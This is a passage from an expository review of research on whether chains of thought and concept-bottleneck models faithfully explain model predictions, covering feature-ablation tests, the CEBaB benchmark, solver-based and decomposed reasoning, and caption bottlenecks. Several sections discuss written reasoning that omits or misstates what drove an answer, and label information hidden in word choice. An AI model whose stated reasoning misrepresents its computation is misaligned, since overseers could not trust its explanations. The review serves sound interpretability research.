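They applied the test to five open models with about 2 to 9 billion parameters and four sets of questions, using only questions on which both runs gave the same answer. Removing the shared features lowered the probability substantially, while removing the same number of random unshared features had almost no effect, even when the researchers matched how much the two removals changed the activations.

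The amount of overlap was a poor predictor of its effect. Questions with above-median overlap had an above-median Δp only 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were unrelated. The effect was often largest in the middle-to-late layers, such as layer 24 of 28 in Qwen3-1.7B, and in Llama 3.1 8B it differed by as much as 0.3 between neighboring layers. In case studies, some shared features with a large effect matched nothing in the written chain, which suggests that concepts the model relies on can be missing from the text.

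Wang and colleagues interpret a high Δp as evidence of a faithful chain. That seems too strong, because two runs that end in the same answer are likely to share the features needed to produce it, whatever reasoning the chain contains. In their main example, about Chinese folk art, the chain contains "the answer is B" before the point where they read the features. They do report that the shared features don't merely identify the answer, and that removing them from the run with the chain has a similarly large effect. A more direct check would be to replace the chain with a bad argument for the same answer. If Δp stayed high, it would not be measuring how well the text matches the computation.

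In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?* (AAAI 2026), Chen, Plaat and van Stein inserted features instead of removing them. They gave two small Pythia models school mathematics problems, both alone and after three worked solutions. They then copied feature values from the runs with worked solutions into the runs without them and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer. This made the correct answer more likely in the 2.8-billion-parameter model, but the effect was unreliable and often negative in the 70-million-parameter model.

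In the larger model, randomly chosen features often helped more than the ones that differed most between the formats. Chen and colleagues conclude that useful information is spread over many moderately active features. The result could also have arisen because they trained a separate autoencoder for each format, so feature 17 in one may not represent the same thing as feature 17 in the other. Wang and colleagues used a single autoencoder for both runs to avoid this problem.

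The experiment also provides little evidence about written reasoning. The features came from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any steps, so the experiment compares prompts with and without worked examples. The features could not serve as named concepts either. A language model described each feature, and the researchers checked how well the description predicted when the feature was active. For the larger model with worked examples, the average correlation was only 0.056.

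### Restaurant reviews with known changes

Concept-based explanations can be checked against measured effects in the same way. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) introduced a benchmark for this purpose, built from 2,299 restaurant reviews. Crowd workers rewrote each review to change one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) and keep the others the same. For example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" might become "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". Other workers labeled every version for each aspect and rated it from one to five stars. The benchmark contains 15,089 texts, and in 99% of the edits the majority of labelers agreed that the aspect had changed as intended.

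People wrote the edits, so the benchmark doesn't rely on a language model to edit the text correctly. An edit's effect on a classifier is the classifier's output for the edited review minus its output for the original. The table compares the average change in human ratings with that in the ratings predicted by BERT, a small language model, when an aspect went from negative to positive.

| Aspect | Change in human rating | Change in BERT's rating |
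|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Service and ambiance affected BERT more strongly than they affected people. A faithful explanation of BERT should report an effect of 1.42 for service, even though 0.98 is closer to how people judge restaurants.

Abraham and colleagues scored six methods by the distance between the effect each one predicted and the effect they measured:

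- CONEXP compares the model's average output for reviews with different values of the concept.
- S-Learner fits a simple regression that predicts the model's output from the concept labels.
- TCAV measures how sensitive the output is to a concept's direction in the internal activations.
- ConceptSHAP divides credit for the output among the concepts.
- INLP removes a concept from the activations by repeated linear projection.
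- CausaLM trains another version of the model whose activations lack the concept.

A simple baseline did best overall. It searched for another real review with the labels that the edited review should have, and estimated the effect as the difference between the model's outputs for that review and the original. INLP matched it at predicting the direction of an effect, and S-Learner was the only other method to match the best result on any measure. However, the baseline and S-Learner were given the change to predict and used estimated labels for all four aspects, whereas TCAV, ConceptSHAP and CausaLM had neither of these.

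All six methods explain an existing classifier from outside. S-Learner is the most similar to a concept bottleneck because it also predicts an output from concept values, but the classifier it explains doesn't use those values. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) used the same reviews for another explainer, with either the human edits or similar real reviews as counterfactuals.

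### Scoring a bottleneck and a chain on the same review

None of the studies described here tests a concept bottleneck and a chain of thought in the same way on the same task. CEBaB's edited reviews would allow this comparison, because both kinds of model can predict a star rating and both kinds of explanation refer to aspects of the review.

In the invented example below, a review praises the food, the service and the quiet room. An editor deletes each kind of praise in turn and records how far the predicted rating falls. The concept-bottleneck model's explanation lists each concept's contribution in stars. The language model generates many answers, and a reader counts how often the reasoning cites each concept. For simplicity, each deletion has the same effect on both models, but in a real test, researchers would have to measure the effects separately for each model.

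| Concept | Measured effect (stars) | Bottleneck's contribution (stars) | Chains that cite it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.0 | 0.8 | 90% |
| Service | 0.4 | 0.4 | 10% |
| Quiet room | 0.1 | 0.3 | 80% |
| Correlation with effects | | 0.99 | 0.30 |

The chain scores poorly because it often mentions the quiet room, which hardly mattered, and seldom mentions the service, which mattered four times as much. The bottleneck's score is nearly perfect, although its table overstates the effect of the quiet room threefold because its "quiet room" score leaks information about the food. Deleting the praise for the food removes the food concept's contribution of 0.8 and lowers the contribution of "quiet room" by 0.2, which gives the measured effect of 1.0. Deleting the praise for the quiet room lowers the "quiet room" contribution by only 0.1.

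A concept intervention would have missed this because it tests only the final predictor. Setting the "quiet room" score to zero by hand lowers the rating by 0.3, as the table predicts. Editing the review also tests the concept encoder.

The correlation also doesn't reflect errors of scale. If a side channel carried half of every effect, so that the bottleneck's contributions were 0.4, 0.2 and 0.15, its correlation would still be 0.99. The average error would rise from 0.13 stars, the figure for the contributions in the table, to 0.28. Average error is therefore the more accurate measure, but it can't be applied to the chain of thought, because citation rates aren't measured in stars.

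A model whose chains cited the three concepts 55%, 49% and 46% of the time would have a correlation of 1.00, but someone who read a single chain would learn almost nothing about which concept mattered most. The bottleneck, by contrast, gives each concept's contribution for every review.

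## Systems that must answer from their own written text

A language model that rates a restaurant review can look back at the whole review when it chooses the rating, whatever its reasoning has cited. Some systems remove this option by splitting the work into two stages. The first stage reads the input x and writes a text z, and the second computes the answer a from the text alone:

z ~ p(z | x), a = f(z)

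The text has the same role as the concept layer in a bottleneck model, and it is all the input that f receives. But the text may leave out what led the first stage to write it, and f may respond to something in the text other than its meaning.

### Code that a solver runs

Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, prompted a language model to turn each question into a program, with English comments that divide the question into smaller ones. A solver, such as a Python interpreter, runs the program to get the answer. For "Would a pear sink in water?", the model first states the densities of a pear and of water in English, then rewrites them as statements in Datalog, a logic programming language. The solver compares the two densities and returns the answer that the pear would not sink.

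With Codex, a language model trained on code, this method beat an ordinary chain of thought on nine of ten benchmarks. The relative gain in accuracy was 6.3% on mathematical word problems and 21.4% on questions about family relationships. Some of the second gain probably came from the solver, which came with rules such as "a daughter's son is a grandson". When Lyu and colleagues chose answers by majority vote, the model had to write 40 programs per question, although the ordinary chain of thought also needed 40 samples. A more lasting limitation is that the method works only for questions the model can express in a form a solver accepts.

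The guarantee covers the step from program to answer. It doesn't show why the model wrote that program, and Lyu and colleagues say they don't claim the translation stage is interpretable. A program consisting of the single line "answer = 5" would satisfy the guarantee. The pear program could have the same problem, though less obviously. Any density below that of water gives the same answer, so a model whose internal computation already favoured "no" could have produced a number to fit, much as the trigonometry chain worked backwards to 0.8.

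The English comments are not guaranteed to be faithful, because the solver ignores them and nothing in the main experiments forced them to match the code. Someone who relies on the comments because they can't read the code is relying on an ordinary chain of thought.

### Subquestions in separate contexts

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, kept the reasoning in English and restricted what the model could read at each step:

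1. The model reads the question and lists simpler subquestions.
2. It answers each subquestion in a new prompt that doesn't contain the original question.
3. It inserts these answers into the remaining subquestions where they are needed, and repeats the process until it has enough information.
4. It reads the original question again, together with all the subquestions and their answers, and gives a final answer.

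One of their questions is whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members. Suppose the prompt also includes a professor's opinion that the answer is yes. The prompt for the subquestion "How many members does Guster have?" would omit that opinion, so the opinion couldn't affect the answer unless the model had copied it into the subquestion.

The experiment used a model with the same base as Claude 1.3 and 1,200 questions from four datasets. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also tested a version in which the model wrote all the subquestions and answers in one context. In the table, higher sensitivity means the edit had more effect on the final answer.

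| Measure | Worked examples, no reasoning | Chain of thought | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.7% | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the text | – | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Sensitivity to inserted mistakes | – | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy when the prompt is biased | −10.5 | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

Answering subquestions in separate contexts lowered accuracy by 4.2 points compared with a chain of thought and required several model calls per question, but it cut the effect of a biased prompt to about a third. Keeping the biased prompt out of the intermediate steps evidently helped. The subquestion format can't explain the reduction, because it made the effect of the bias worse when used in a single context.

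But step 4 breaks the separation because the final prompt contains the original question, including any hint, so the model can disregard the subanswers. With worked examples and no reasoning, it got 79.7% of the questions right, so it probably didn't need the subanswers for most of them. Edit tests therefore have to measure how much the final answer depends on the subanswers, whereas using a solver guarantees that the answer depends on the written text. The model also reads the hint in step 1 and might choose subquestions that favour the hinted answer.

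### Questions about concepts in a text

*Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck* (Ludan, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) describes Text Bottleneck Models, which classify a text by asking GPT-4 questions about it. A program turns each answer into a score of +1, −1 or 0, and a linear layer predicts the label or rating from the scores, without using the text itself. Sun and colleagues later adapted these models as a comparison for CB-LLM.

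GPT-4 also proposes the concepts, one at a time, after reading training texts that the current model gets wrong. Suppose two restaurant reviews praise the food and the atmosphere, but one gives five stars and the other gives three because the menu is short. A model with only the concepts "food quality" and "atmosphere" can't tell the reviews apart, so GPT-4 might propose "menu variety". The model keeps a new concept only if it improves predictions on a sample of training texts.

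Ludan and colleagues' concept-bottleneck model averaged 89.6% accuracy across three sentiment tasks, compared with 90.0% for a fine-tuned GPT-3.5. Across six other tasks, it averaged 74.5% and GPT-3.5 averaged 82.3%, with the largest gap on fake news (75.5% against 95.0%). Each concept needs its own GPT-4 query, so a model with the maximum of 30 concepts makes 30 queries per text. Because this is expensive, Ludan and colleagues tested most datasets on only 250 texts.

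The linear layer's only inputs are the concept scores, so their weighted sum is guaranteed to account for the whole prediction, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4 scored the concepts correctly. Ludan and colleagues had crowd workers answer the same questions to check the scores. The median correlation between the workers' scores and GPT-4's was 0.81 for the restaurant concepts and 0.32 for the fake-news concepts, so people often disagreed with the scores behind the fake-news explanations. For one concept, "Fact Checking", GPT-4 asserted that texts could be fact-checked although it had no outside sources to consult.

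Three of the researchers also rated the concepts and found that 15% of them directly performed the task, which Ludan and colleagues call leakage. This differs from extra information hidden in a score, because a concept called "overall opinion of the restaurant" could be accurately named. But the explanation would then amount to little more than that the review is positive because the reviewer's opinion is positive, and the reasoning behind that judgement would remain inside GPT-4.

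Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, reduced the number of concepts to score. Their method starts with a short list, often about five concepts, and repeatedly drops one and has a language model suggest replacements. The language model sees only part of the training data, S, and the rest determines the probability of accepting a replacement:

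α = min(1, p(y_rest | y_S, new concepts) / p(y_rest | y_S, old concepts))

If the held-out labels are half as probable under the new list as under the old one, the method accepts the new list half the time. With five concepts and five rounds, it makes 25 such decisions, whereas Feng and colleagues say that earlier methods score hundreds or thousands of concepts. The rule protects against useless suggestions, but it favors concepts that predict the label, whether or not their names are accurate. A concept is more likely to stay on the list if its scores happen to carry extra information about the label.

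### Written descriptions of images

In 2026, *Simulating Concept Bottlenecks with Vision-Language Models* introduced LangCBM, which applies the idea to images. A vision-language model, which accepts images and text, describes each visual concept in words. A lightweight extraction and classification stage then turns the descriptions into concept values and a label. For a bird, the model might write "there is a red patch on the shoulder". The extractor would record the patch as present, and the classifier would use that value. An expert who disagreed could correct the value.

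LangCBM's training has a supervised fine-tuning stage, in which the model learns to reproduce example outputs. In an optional reinforcement learning stage, the model generates its own outputs, and training makes those that earn a higher reward more likely. On artificial and real images, LangCBM predicted both concepts and labels with accuracy competitive with other bottleneck models, and its accuracy was high after corrections. The high accuracy after corrections is evidence that the classifier uses the concept values, but it doesn't show that the vision-language model looked at the relevant part of the image before describing it.

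The effect of the reinforcement stage on faithfulness depends on the reward. A reward for correct labels would act much like joint training in the first bottlenecks, because it reinforces any description that helps the classifier, whether through its meaning or through a quirk of wording. A reward for correct concept values would do less to encourage such quirks. The effect also depends on the extractor. If it passes on only "present" or "absent", the classifier receives the same input for "a vivid red patch" as for "a red patch".

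In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026), the classifier takes the descriptions themselves as input. For most datasets, a frozen vision-language model writes five captions per image, following a prompt that asks for visible features and discourages naming the category. A program replaces any category names that still appear with a neutral phrase such as "the object". A fine-tuned RoBERTa model then computes a score for every category from each caption and averages the scores across captions. The table compares the result with HybridCBM, a bottleneck model that uses image features and adds learned concepts to a list from a language model.

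| Images | Caption model | HybridCBM |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.4% | 97.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.1% | 86.2% |
| Birds | 76.9% | 84.3% |
| Food | 93.7% | 92.6% |
| Flowers | 84.2% | 99.2% |
| ImageNet | 73.9% | 83.7% |

The caption model is slightly ahead on food and 15 points behind on flowers. Cagliyan and colleagues warn that such comparisons are limited, since the systems process images with different networks, but they accept that captions lose some visual information. They add that their method can't explain an existing image classifier because it replaces the classifier.

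*Explanation Bottleneck Models* (2024) presents an earlier system that writes an explanation of an image and predicts the label from it. According to Cagliyan and colleagues, the classifier in that system also receives image features. This side channel could let the classifier predict the label even if the explanation were useless.

### Leakage through wording

Cagliyan and colleagues call their design leakage-free by construction. The classifier never sees the image, and training can't adapt the captions to the classifier because the captioning model is frozen. But a frozen model may already describe different categories in different words, and the classifier can learn that pattern.

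If two equally common species, A and B, have wings of the same red, the captioning model might still write "crimson wings" in 70% of A's captions and 30% of B's, and "red wings" in the rest. A reader learns the same fact from either phrase. But a classifier that chooses A when it sees "crimson" and B otherwise is right 70% of the time from one caption, and 84% of the time from a majority vote over five if the word choices are independent. Averaging over captions, which is meant to make predictions steadier, therefore also strengthens the signal from word choice. Eight two-way choices of wording could in principle distinguish 256 categories, more than the 200 bird species.

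This is the same fault as the scores of 0.91 and 0.97 that both meant "red wing", except that the variation is between synonyms instead of decimals. It affects corrections in the same way, because an editor who changes "crimson" to "red" just to simplify the wording could change the predicted species.

Converting the text to yes-or-no values removes most of this leakage, as rounding does for scores, but it doesn't help when errors in those values depend on the category. For example, a vision-language model that recognises a cardinal may report a crest because cardinals have crests, even when a leaf hides the top of the bird's head. If the word "cardinal" is deleted from the caption, the caption still mentions the crest.

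The closest published test is the rewording experiment by Lanham and colleagues, in which paraphrasing a chain of thought barely changed accuracy. This suggests that the 2023 assistant they tested did not rely much on the exact wording of its reasoning. The result is weaker evidence about a caption classifier, which trains on thousands of captions from one source and can use any regularity in their wording to improve its predictions.

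Cagliyan and colleagues tested their captions by adding to them. To find the concepts behind each category, they delete a phrase from a caption and measure how much the total for the correct category falls:

Δ = max(0, total with the phrase − total without it)

They then took images from the 20 categories that the model most often got wrong and added the top-ranked phrase for the correct category to every caption. Accuracy rose from 41.7% to 55.5% on birds, with similar gains on flowers and CIFAR-100. This confirms that the phrases influence the classifier. But they ranked highly because deleting them lowered the total for that category, so adding them was likely to raise it. A phrase like "crimson wings" could improve accuracy in this way as easily as one that describes a real difference between the species. The formula also sets negative values to zero, so the list omits phrases that counted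 against the category.

A better test would have another model, without access to the images, reword every caption. Researchers would then train a new classifier on the reworded captions and compare its accuracy with the original classifier's. They would need a new classifier because unfamiliar phrasing alone could lower the old one's accuracy. A large fall in accuracy would suggest that the original wording carried information beyond its meaning, provided that the rewording kept all the facts. The cardinal's invented crest would survive the rewording, so detecting it would take a counterfactual input, such as a photograph edited to remove the crest.
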